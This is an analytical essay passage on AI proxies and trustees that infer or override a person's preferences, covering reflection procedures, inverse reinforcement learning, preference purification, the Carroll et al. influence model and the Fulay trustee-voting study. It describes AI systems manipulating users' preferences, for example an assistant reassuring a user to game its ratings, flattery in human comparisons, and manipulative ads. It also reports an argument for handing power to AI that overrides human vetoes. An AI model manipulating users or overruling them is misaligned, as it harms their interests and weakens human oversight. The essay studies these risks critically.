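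But Samuel is also deciding how much belonging matters compared with independence, and whether never reopening a commitment makes it better. His reading changes how he weighs these considerations. There is no correct weighting for a proxy to restore unless one is right regardless of what he thinks, and Railton's kind of theory was supposed to work without assuming that.

### Choosing a procedure

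A proxy could try to remove the effect of order by having a simulated Samuel alternate between the folders a page at a time. It could also run both orders and average the results. In the model the average is 0, which would suggest that Samuel is indifferent, although he would not be indifferent after either reading. Or it could simulate a hundred Samuels, let them argue for ten years and hold a vote. These are all reasonable ways to reflect, and they may give different answers. Choosing among them is itself a value judgment about how much weight to give first impressions, solitude, argument and majority opinion.

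Samuel could choose the procedure himself, but his upbringing taught him to consult the elders before reading any critics, while a friend who left the community thinks he should hear the critics first. If the proxy uses the procedure Samuel favours today, the community's teaching may determine the result. If it uses the procedure he would favour after reflecting properly, it first needs a definition of proper reflection.

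Asking whether Samuel would approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much either. He will probably be glad he began with the case for staying if he stays, and with the critics if he leaves. His approval would show only that the procedure had influenced him, since someone who had gone through a month of indoctrination might also be grateful for it.

Yudkowsky thought that different satisfactory definitions of volition might each lead to a different final definition, or might all end in much the same place. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the aim as laying humanity's possible reflective equilibria on top of one another and acting on whatever has the most coherent support, a description that already allows for more than one equilibrium. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her general principles fit her judgments about particular cases and she no longer feels a need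 to revise either.

Defenders of idealizing can reply that they don't need complete agreement. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men are plainly bald. In the same way, Samuel's reflection may not settle whether he should go, but it may still rule out many other choices, such as cutting off his sister or gambling away his savings. Researchers could partly test how much reflection leaves open by giving the same folders to many real people in a random order, waiting a month and comparing their views. If people who read the folders in different orders ended up with similar views, order would matter much less than Samuel's case suggests.

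### What a proxy could report to Samuel

The proxy could give Samuel one answer, such as "on reflection, you would leave". To do so, it must pick a procedure for reflection, and he could not know that a different one would have led to the answer "stay". One answer is defensible if he chose the procedure himself. He might ask what he would think if he read the critics first and then spent a month with his brother, who is still a member. The proxy could try to predict that, and he would know what the prediction depended on.

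The proxy could instead report a range. It might show Samuel that he tends to stay when he starts from the members' accounts and to leave when he starts from the critics', and that the difference depends on how he thinks about reopening a commitment. That is probably the most useful thing he could learn, because he can then think about that question directly. A percentage would be less informative and could mislead him. If he left in 60 of 100 simulations, that figure would depend on how many began with the critics' accounts, and it could have been 40 if more had begun with the members'.

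Finally, the proxy could report only the points on which all reasonable procedures agree. Suppose that Samuel, whether he stays or leaves, would want children in the community to learn science until they are 16. The proxy could then support a bill that required it. But if he would support a bill to give the community's schools public money only if he stayed, the proxy should ask him or abstain. Someone still has to judge which procedures are reasonable. Almost everyone would exclude deception and sleep deprivation, but a month's retreat with the elders is harder to classify. The more procedures the proxy admits, the fewer points of agreement it will find, so it should tell Samuel which ones it used.

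These reports need not carry equal weight in every decision. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to heed a predicted "no" more readily than it acted on a predicted "yes". If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The same caution would help Samuel if the elders asked him to sign his house over to the community. Even if he would regret it after only one of the two readings, the proxy has good reason to advise him to wait, since he can give the house away later but may not get it back.

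Yudkowsky's AI would also leave a question open and call a programmer, rather than guess, when spread and muddle were too high. A personal proxy could call its owner. But in the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that strict requirements for agreement would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' original rules, so he demoted those requirements to features that people might choose later. This is less of a worry for a personal proxy like Samuel's, because he can change his instructions whenever he likes.

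### The case for morally reflective AI

Someone might hope that a wiser AI could settle which way of reflecting is best. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided those systems think carefully about moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. The essay is a personal guest post for Forethought, a research organization where the pseudonymous author was a visiting scholar. It is about how civilization should be governed and focuses mainly on what would be best, regardless of what any one citizen wants.

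Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly every past society practised some serious injustice that seemed normal at the time, so it would be surprising if ours did not. An AI that locked in today's values could make our moral errors permanent, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on everyone who came later. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to become more virtuous, faster and better at reasoning than people, and thinks that advice from them wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they find strange. The essay's conditions for handing decisions to AI are that the systems should be free of hidden aims, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences, far more intelligent than people and still willing to change their values, and that they should have a record of good decisions where less was at stake.

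The essay also offers a reason why individuals should accept the results. If someone is about to drink a liquid that she would refuse if she knew it was poisoned, she has a reason not to drink it now. Likewise, if she would pursue some aim after further reflection, she has a reason to pursue it already. In the poison case, as with Fred's boxes, one missing fact changes the choice, and nearly everyone would accept the correction. But Samuel's aims would depend on how he reflected, so on this argument he has a reason to stay and a reason to leave.

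An AI's reflection could lead it to values that are neither true nor recognizably human. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that handing power to an AI after arbitrary reflection could be disastrous, and proposes first confirming that the AI is good at philosophy, for instance by surveying professional philosophers. People could then ask it whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the AI should follow them. Otherwise, it should pursue a reasonable compromise between the moral views people would reach on reflection.

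Philosophers could check whether the AI's arguments were valid and whether it had overlooked objections. But to judge whether it had balanced intuition and theory correctly, they would need a standard for good reflection, and they disagree about that. The compromise has a similar weakness. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that after reflection 50% of people might accept one theory of population ethics, 30% another and 20% a third, and that the AI would give each theory influence in proportion. If the order in which people hear the arguments affects which theory they accept, those percentages also depend on the procedure.

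Another objection is that reflection might push an AI towards a tidy moral system that people dislike. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherent moral beliefs, people should welcome the push, and if it doesn't, an AI that is good at philosophy won't care about coherence. But an AI might care about coherence even if rationality doesn't require it, because its developers trained it to be consistent or because the philosophers who tested it gave higher marks to systematic answers.

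Many people would prefer a hybrid, in which AI advises and humans decide. Bentham's Bulldog replies that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's chess. The comparison is fair when everyone agrees on what counts as winning, as with preventing a war or curing a disease. But Samuel and the AI may not agree on what would make his life a success, and then his veto is one of the few things that connect the result to what he wants.

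The essay suggests guarding against an irreversible mistake with a legal process for taking power back and a rule that the leading AI models from several companies must agree on a plan. Their agreement would be weak evidence if the models had learned from much the same data.

Bentham's Bulldog also approvingly quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which allows for the possibility that reflection doesn't converge. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop in ways that people endorse. If there is neither, it should follow the guidance's own ideals, as refined by forms of reflection that people committed to those ideals "would readily endorse". The last condition resembles Yudkowsky's short distance, and a proxy could apply it to one person by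 considering only the kinds of reflection that its owner would readily accept today. This would protect Samuel from conclusions he found incomprehensible. But if he had learned as a child never to read the critics, his proxy would never consider what he might think after reading them.

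## Can an AI infer a person's interests from what they say and do?

Before a proxy can predict what its owner would want on reflection, it has to learn what she cares about now, mostly from her choices and remarks. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring goals from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the software learns to act so that its total score is high. The inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. A developer might prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a copy can't do better than the person and may fail in situations she has never faced, such as a vote on a new bill.

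The method needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they mostly choose the better option and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost them:

probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(value of the option)

Suppose Ines drinks tea on 27 mornings out of 30 and coffee on the other three. The odds are 9 to 1, so the method estimates that she values tea above coffee by ln 9, or about 2.2 units, which seems reasonable. Suppose she also scrolls through short videos in bed until one o'clock on 27 nights out of 30, and the next morning she tells her AI assistant that she wishes she had gone to sleep. From her choices alone, the method estimates that she values scrolling above sleep by the same 2.2 units. It treats a mistake as noise only if she makes it rarely. If she makes it regularly, the method counts it as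 a preference, and a longer record of the same behavior would only strengthen that conclusion.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

To account for people's biases, some researchers build particular ones into the method, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer the person's goals and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could infer both without being told which biases to expect. They use the word "planner" for everything that leads from a person's goals to her actions, including her skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions, so the task is like finding two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

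Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help it. Even then, it could explain Ines's behaviour in at least three ways:

- Ines is perfectly rational. Her goals, R, give one point to whatever she actually does in each situation and nothing to any alternative, and she always chooses the highest score.
- Ines always chooses the worst option. Her goals are −R, which take away a point for whatever she actually does.
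- Ines has no goals. Every outcome scores 0, and she simply follows fixed rules that produce the same actions.

All three explanations predict that she will scroll tonight and complain tomorrow, but they differ on what would count as helping her. If the first is right, she needs no help. If the second is right, an assistant should stop her from doing nearly everything she does. If the third is right, nothing would make any difference to her. A digital twin that predicted her every action would fit all three equally well.

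Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule they call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and their argument has three steps:

1. Every explanation of Ines's behaviour is enough to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
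2. The three strange explanations add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

The first two steps follow mathematically if the programming language is reasonable. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how complicated human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would contain many details like this.

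Another part of the result does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose Ines wants to sleep and has a weak will. If the AI reverses both her goals and the way she pursues them, it gets an explanation that is about as simple and fits her behaviour exactly. The AI therefore can't use Occam's razor to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what ought to count as a mistake and observation alone cannot supply them. Some are easy to accept. For example, if two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has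 almost certainly made a mistake. Others are plausible but less certain, such as that people are more likely to act against their own interests when they are tired, or that they usually mean what they say about themselves.

An AI could learn such assumptions from people's judgments of one another, but these judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which of two gambles was rational after hearing an argument. People's accounts of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. A language model has probably absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, so a chatbot would be unlikely to suggest that Ines hates everything she does, and the strangest explanations are less of a practical worry. But the chatbot's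 conclusions about her would also depend on a mixture of other people's ideas about weakness and good sense, which she did not choose and can't easily inspect.

The process that produces a choice is another possible source of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet, so they compare hands. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which calculation she had made. But the reader would have to know what the variables in the code stood for, and nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

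### Scrolling at night and regretting it in the morning

Ines's record also fits three ordinary explanations, which are harder to dismiss than the strange ones. First, she may enjoy scrolling and not mean the regret she expresses in the morning. People complain about their phones much as they complain about the weather, and she may think a responsible adult should express regret. If so, her assistant should not try to stop her from scrolling.

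She may instead want to sleep but be unable to put the phone down. In that case, the assistant would help her by locking the app at eleven.

Or she may mean both. Ines deals with patients all day and with her children until ten, and the videos fill the only two hours she has to herself. At midnight she cares about having that time and at seven about being rested, and neither is a mistake. In that case, locking the app would give her more rest by taking away time she also values.

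The assistant could look for more evidence by offering her a lock for the app when she is neither tired nor tempted, such as at noon. If she paid five pounds for it, her regret would probably be sincere. But this would not show whether she had a weak will or two conflicting interests, because in either case she might buy the lock and then be annoyed at midnight to find the app closed. A better experiment would be to help her free an hour at eight in the evening. If she then stopped scrolling without much effort, she had probably wanted time to herself. If she kept the free hour and still scrolled until one, weak will would be more likely.

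### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the weak-will explanation into a mathematical model. They compare an online platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take the bowl away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive System 1, which responds only to the video on the screen, and a forward-looking System 2, whose preferences they treat as the user's actual ones.

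After each video, there is a probability p that system 1 carries the user straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". There is also a probability q that system 2 is still interested. While it is, each video is worth v on average, and the time the video takes would be worth W elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when system 1 lets go. This gives:

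expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos she watches while system 2 is interested, and the second covers the ones she watches afterwards on impulse. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform altogether. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
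|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of her visit can't tell apart the two changes from five videos to seven, though one raises her benefit and the other removes most of it. In the last row she quits the platform just after she had seemed to like it more and more. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so the mistake comes from how it interprets their behaviour. A well-meaning AI proxy with the same data could make the same mistake.

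In the model, System 2 decides whether Ines opens the app, and it correctly expects some impulsive scrolling. So if she opens the app nearly every night, her visits must on average do her at least as much good as harm. She would regret the last hour, so her assistant should help her stop at midnight rather than keep her off the app. This conclusion assumes that opening the app is a considered decision, so it fails if the phone is on her pillow and she picks it up without thinking.

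Treating system 2 as the real Ines is also a normative assumption. Someone could accept all the numbers and still say that system 1 reflects what she enjoys, while system 2 reflects what other people think she should do with her evenings. Kleinberg and colleagues are open about their choice, but no record of her visits could support it.

### Is there an error-free chooser to recover?

Many behavioural economists make a similar choice when someone's decisions are inconsistent. They treat some of the decisions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Philosophers and economists call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped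 inside a faulty psychological shell. If no such agent exists, correcting the mistakes may not reveal consistent preferences.

In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but the experiment does not show which price is mistaken. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and more of them chose an unhealthy one if they decided in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Psychologists can explain this by how hunger directs attention, without saying how hungry a person should be when she decides.

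Infante and colleagues also question whether the slow, reflective system could be the rational agent. It probably evolved later than the automatic system and may exist mainly to help with problems the automatic system can't solve, so we have no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that people can identify some mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If a man called Joe is generally concerned about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, this is good evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer by adding details about Joe. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict with themselves. He weighs all this when he is hungry in the cafeteria and chooses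 cake, then weighs it again in front of the mirror, thinking about his waistline, and regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these situations shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

This applies closely to Ines, whose assistant hears from her in the morning, when the downside of scrolling is obvious and the pleasure is over. If it asked at midnight whether she would rather have spent the evening asleep, she might say no. Her regret shows that she values sleep, but it can't show that her morning judgment is correct.

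*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without relying on the doubtful psychology of an inner agent or a special process of reasoning. It takes purified preferences to be the ones a person would have if her attitudes fitted together as rationality requires. But Ines could make her attitudes fit together by giving up the videos or by deciding that two hours to herself are worth being tired, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

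Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", make a more practical argument. A cafeteria has to display something first, and if the display affects what people choose, the cafeteria's director can't simply give them what they already prefer. She may as well arrange the food to make them better off. An assistant on Ines's phone is in the same position, since it must either interrupt her at eleven or leave her alone. Leaving her alone is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't show that there is a right answer about what she wants. Sunstein and Thaler's own test, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", doesn't specify which of her judgments to use.

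The objection is therefore much stronger for some decisions than for others. Infante and colleagues accept that a person who overpays for electricity has made a mistake, and that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. If Ines had deleted and reinstalled the app six times, her case would look more like the drug user's. But the only evidence is that she scrolls every night and regrets it in the morning. That gives her assistant good reason to tell her about the conflict, but much less reason to resolve it for her.

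### When the AI changes what someone wants

Ines's preferences vary with the time of day, and an assistant that talks to her every day could also change them. Suppose its developer trains it to maximize the rating out of 10 she gives it each morning. She gives 8 after a good night's sleep and 3 after a night of scrolling. If encouragement gets her to sleep on 40% of nights, her average rating is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. But the assistant could instead reassure her that late nights do little harm and that she deserves the time. If this raised her rating after a night of scrolling to 7, her average would be 7 even if she scrolled every night. Training would then favour reassurance, although Ines asked for help with sleeping and would be more tired than before.

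Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this kind of incentive. Their model lets a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does, so the same action can get different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, who scores this −100 at first but +100 once he believes them. If doing nothing scores 0, then ten days of conspiracy theories, each scored by Bob as he is that day, total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The total is 0 after two days, so showing him the theories scores higher than doing nothing from the third day on.

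The natural response is to let a different version of Bob do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each:

| Who evaluates the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by changing them early |
| The person at the end | The AI gains by any change that makes them approve in retrospect |
| The person at the start | Early views become fixed, even if the person would outgrow them |
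| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them develop beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at each moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, because its costs come later |
| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

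An AI that uses a person's original preferences to score outcomes can still have a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served this ambition would push him to become a poet, and he would come to hate being one. The AI would keep pushing him because it scored everything by his original wish.

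The rule that uses the person's final evaluation matters most for current chatbots. Companies train language models partly on people's comparisons of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues regard as similar to asking for the person's evaluation at the end. A model can do well in these comparisons by giving a better answer, or by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative and leaving out inconvenient information. Influence can also corrupt the evidence that inverse reinforcement learning uses. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the product.

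These simplified examples show what a scoring rule would reward, but a real system might never discover the strategy or might have safeguards against it. Influence can also be good. If the AI gave Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be exactly the same, yet most people would call it good teaching. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics sometimes can't distinguish such cases, so here too someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

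### Working out preferences together

An AI could help people work out what they think and let them correct its mistakes, instead of inferring their preferences from behaviour. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain on household energy, a subject on which few people have settled views. Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of them. In an interview scheduled for an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three questions about energy policy or services, and compared their answers with those of an agent that used the description. If the answers differed substantially, the software added the participant's comments to the description and the agent tried again. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions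 about five new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The agents did less well on the new scenarios. Some took the same side as their owner throughout, but at least one disagreed almost every time. The agents always chose a side, though people sometimes chose neither. When Fell asked about slowing electric car charging while little renewable power was available, every agent that took the opposite side from its owner supported the idea. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents relied on general principles, but their owners worried about needing the car in an emergency. Agents matched their owners best on questions where people mostly agreed with one another, and an agent could do well on those without knowing much about its owner.

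Some participants also moved towards their agent's view. One liked the idea of using a discounted energy tariff to encourage poorer households to use power at certain times. The agent pointed out how hard this could be for those households, and the participant then said the agent had captured everything they would want. The participant may have reflected well, since the agent raised a relevant fact they had overlooked. Or they may have deferred to a fluent answer, or wanted to seem considerate. Fell argues that taking part in the design encouraged people to trust their agents too much, because they mostly saw cases where the agent ended up agreeing with them.

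The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common any of this is, and some of the disagreements may have arisen because people's answers to unfamiliar questions are unstable. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the participants ended up with more considered views or only with views closer to the model's. A larger study could give everyone the same facts, then randomly assign half of them to discuss the facts with an agent and half to read and think alone. The researchers could question everyone again a month later, without the agent. If the agent users understood the issues better than the others and still disagreed with one another about as much as the others did, the agents probably helped them think. If they understood no more than the others but had moved towards the model's default stance, the agents changed their preferences without informing them.

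## What changes when the AI judges a person's interests instead of repeating their opinions?

A trustee may vote against someone's opinion even when it understands that opinion correctly. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this changes the votes when a language model acts as the trustee. The MIT team had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The team then chose ten contested policies, such as more immigration and a government pension for everyone over 65, and five on which experts largely agree, concerning carbon emissions, tariffs, fluoride in water, vaccination for schoolchildren and genetically modified food. Each policy also had an opposite version, so anyone who supported one should have opposed the other.

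GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each produced three kinds of vote. To find a model's default stance, the researchers gave it no biography and asked whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. For the delegate votes, they gave it a biography and asked how that person would vote. For the trustee votes, they asked it to score from 0 to 100 how good the result would be for that person if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. A formula turned the scores into a vote:

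value of yes = α × (short-term score for yes) + (1 − α) × (long-term score for yes)

The value of no uses the two scores for no, and the higher value wins. Suppose a model scores Marta's pension bill at 40 for yes and 60 for no in the short term, because her pay falls, and at 80 for yes and 50 for no in the long term. Then:

- value of yes = 40α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 40α
- value of no = 60α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 10α

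The trustee votes for the bill if 80 − 40α is greater than 50 + 10α, which is true when α, the weight on the short term, is below 0.6.

The researchers also tried a second formula, and here the paper has a trap for its readers. The model scores six periods of five years each, and later periods count for less:

value of yes = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

A high α favours the short term in the first formula but the long term in this one. If Marta's scores are 40 for yes and 60 for no in the first five years, and 80 for yes and 50 for no in every later period, yes now wins when α is *above* about 0.4. The paper's graphs average the two methods and label the result with a single α, so it is safer to read them by which end favours the long term than by the value of α. The trustee results below all come from the long-term end.

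### What happened to the votes

On contested policies, the trustee votes were closer than the delegate votes to the models' default stances. The voter rows in this table are averages over all four models.

| Votes matching the model's default stance, contested policies | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |
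| Republican voters | 19% | about 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |

The default stances were mostly liberal, so Republicans started furthest from them. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default also rose more among lower-income voters, from 54% to 76% for those earning under $50,000, compared with 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

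On the other five policies, most models' trustee votes moved towards the experts' views. Agreement rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and by 4 for Claude Haiku. Average support across the models for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Among Republican voters, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%.

On some individual policies, however, the trustee votes moved away from the model's default stance. Claude Sonnet's default was against raising the minimum wage, but it supported a rise in 72% of its trustee votes, compared with 64% of its delegate votes. Claude Haiku's default was against considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, but its support rose from 43% of delegate votes to 74% of trustee votes. Both models' votes moved further to the left. GPT-4o moved slightly away from its default on prison sentences and tariffs.

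GPT-4o-mini's exceptions are more troubling. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, against the experts' advice, but voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them when the wording changed. Similarly, it voted to ban genetically modified food for 97% and to allow it for 100%. Fulay and colleagues trace the inconsistency mainly to these two subjects, and suspect that the model was not capable enough to give stable scores. It was steadier on carbon emissions, where it supported restrictions for all the voters and opposed leaving emissions unrestricted for 85% of them. Claude Sonnet did much better on this check. Its agreement with its default also rose on nine of the ten contested policies when they were worded the opposite way.

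### Better judgment or the model's politics?

One of the imaginary voters, Margaret Thompson, is a conservative in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes at any α. This could be better judgment, since Margaret needs the money and many poorer conservatives may well gain from programmes they oppose.

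The cause could also be the model's own politics. A model that approves of public pensions may find it easier to think of their benefits for Margaret than their costs, and its scores would then lean the same way for every voter. The results on tariffs and vaccines can't distinguish between the two explanations. The trustee votes there moved towards the experts' views, but the models' default stances already matched those views almost without exception, so a trustee that merely copied its default would have moved the same way.

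Expert agreement is also an odd test for someone's personal trustee. Economists may be right that low tariffs are good for the country, while a particular steelworker has a job only because of a tariff. A trustee that voted with the economists would score well on this test, but the steelworker might lose his job as a result.

I suspect the scoring question explains part of the shift. The model was asked what each result would do for the voter, and a pension or free health care obviously benefits one person, while its cost is spread over all taxpayers. Asking this about 100 people could produce near-unanimous support for public spending even from a model with no political leaning. The question's focus on the voter would also explain why Claude Sonnet's trustee votes favoured a higher minimum wage when its default stance did not. Under this question, Margaret's belief in self-reliance counts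 only if acting against it would make her life worse. In the terms used for Marta, the trustee was estimating Margaret's welfare, which may differ from her reflective preference.

Imaginary voters can't show which explanation is right, because there is no real Margaret who can study the pension plan and change her mind, or live with it for ten years and say how it went. The starting figure of 19% for Republicans is also doubtful. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins stereotype people, so the figure may describe a caricature of Republicans, and some of the rise to 62% may have come only from removing that caricature.

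### An experiment that could tell

Researchers would need real voters from all parties. They could ask each person about 20 bills. A model would then record its default stance on each bill and its delegate and trustee votes for each person, without anyone being shown the results. A random half of the voters would spend a month with briefings written by human advocates on both sides, while the other half would get nothing. Then everyone would vote again.

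The useful cases are those where the trustee disagreed with someone's first vote. If the briefed voters moved towards their trustees' votes more than the others did, even on bills where the trustee had departed from the model's default, the scores would have reflected something about those people. If the briefed voters kept their first votes, the trustee would have been wrong about what they wanted on reflection. It could still have been right about their welfare, but testing that would take years. Researchers could, for example, score in advance how a higher minimum wage would affect real workers, then follow workers in states that raised it and in states that did not.

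A cheaper check, which needs no voters, would be to give the same biographies to models with different politics and see whether Margaret's trustee changes its vote. But few such models exist. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through political role-play and scored them from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged right of centre, but by too little to rule out chance. A model's default stance also depends on the task. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them, while Grok's more often supported the proposition, whatever it was. But a trustee has to vote, so even a model that stays neutral as a writing assistant would have to score one side higher.

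The four models in the MIT experiment were old by late 2026. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026) published a peer-reviewed version that March with the same conclusions, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models. The closest later evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, whose agents represented members of the Korean panel on two nuclear reactors. The real members studied materials from both sides before meeting for three days. The undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, but among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors barely changed, from 57.0% to 59.2%. The agents read short summaries of the arguments and debated in groups of six. All six models, including GPT-6-sol, ended with a majority for stopping construction, and support for finishing the reactors ranged from 31% to 49%.

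These agents predicted citizens' views rather than scoring their interests, knew only five facts about each person, and had a much thinner debate than the real one. Still, newer models were wrong about how a group of real people would vote after careful thought. Agents that debated alone ended up with similar results, so hearing other agents made little difference. A trustee needs better evidence than a plausible chain of reasoning before it claims to know what Marta would think after a month of study.

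### The case for overruling people

Paternalism means steering or overruling someone for her own good. It is easiest to defend when the person has her facts wrong. Suppose Marta wants healthy teeth but has read that fluoride is a poison, and her town is voting on whether to remove it from the water. A delegate would vote to remove it, as she wishes, and so raise her risk of tooth decay. A trustee that voted to keep the fluoride would serve her own aim, although explaining the evidence to her would be better if she had ten minutes to spare.

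Sunstein's argument that some steering is unavoidable applies to pensions as well as cafeterias. An employer must either enrol staff by default or leave them out, and many will stay wherever they start. In *The Ethics of Influence* he accepts that officials must be open about such nudges, avoid manipulation and not use them to keep themselves in power.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, replies that this proves less than it seems to. The employer could make everyone choose, and many decisions come out much the same however the options are worded. He compares nudging to urban planning: every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner. Similarly, every choice is presented in some way, but nobody has to design the presentation to influence people. He grants that nobody has the attention to decide everything actively. But once Sunstein has added his conditions,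 someone has to make a political judgment about each nudge, so experts can't treat nudging as a neutral technique to apply wherever it raises welfare. A trustee's votes also require a political judgment in each case.

### The case against

The main objection is that Marta may know things about her life that the trustee doesn't, and that deciding for herself may matter to her even when she decides badly. Voting adds another objection, because a doctor who overrules a patient mostly affects that patient, but a law affects everybody, and Marta's vote is her share in deciding what is fair. She may oppose a subsidy that would benefit her because she thinks others need the money more, and a trustee that votes for it anyway replaces her judgment about fairness with her self-interest.

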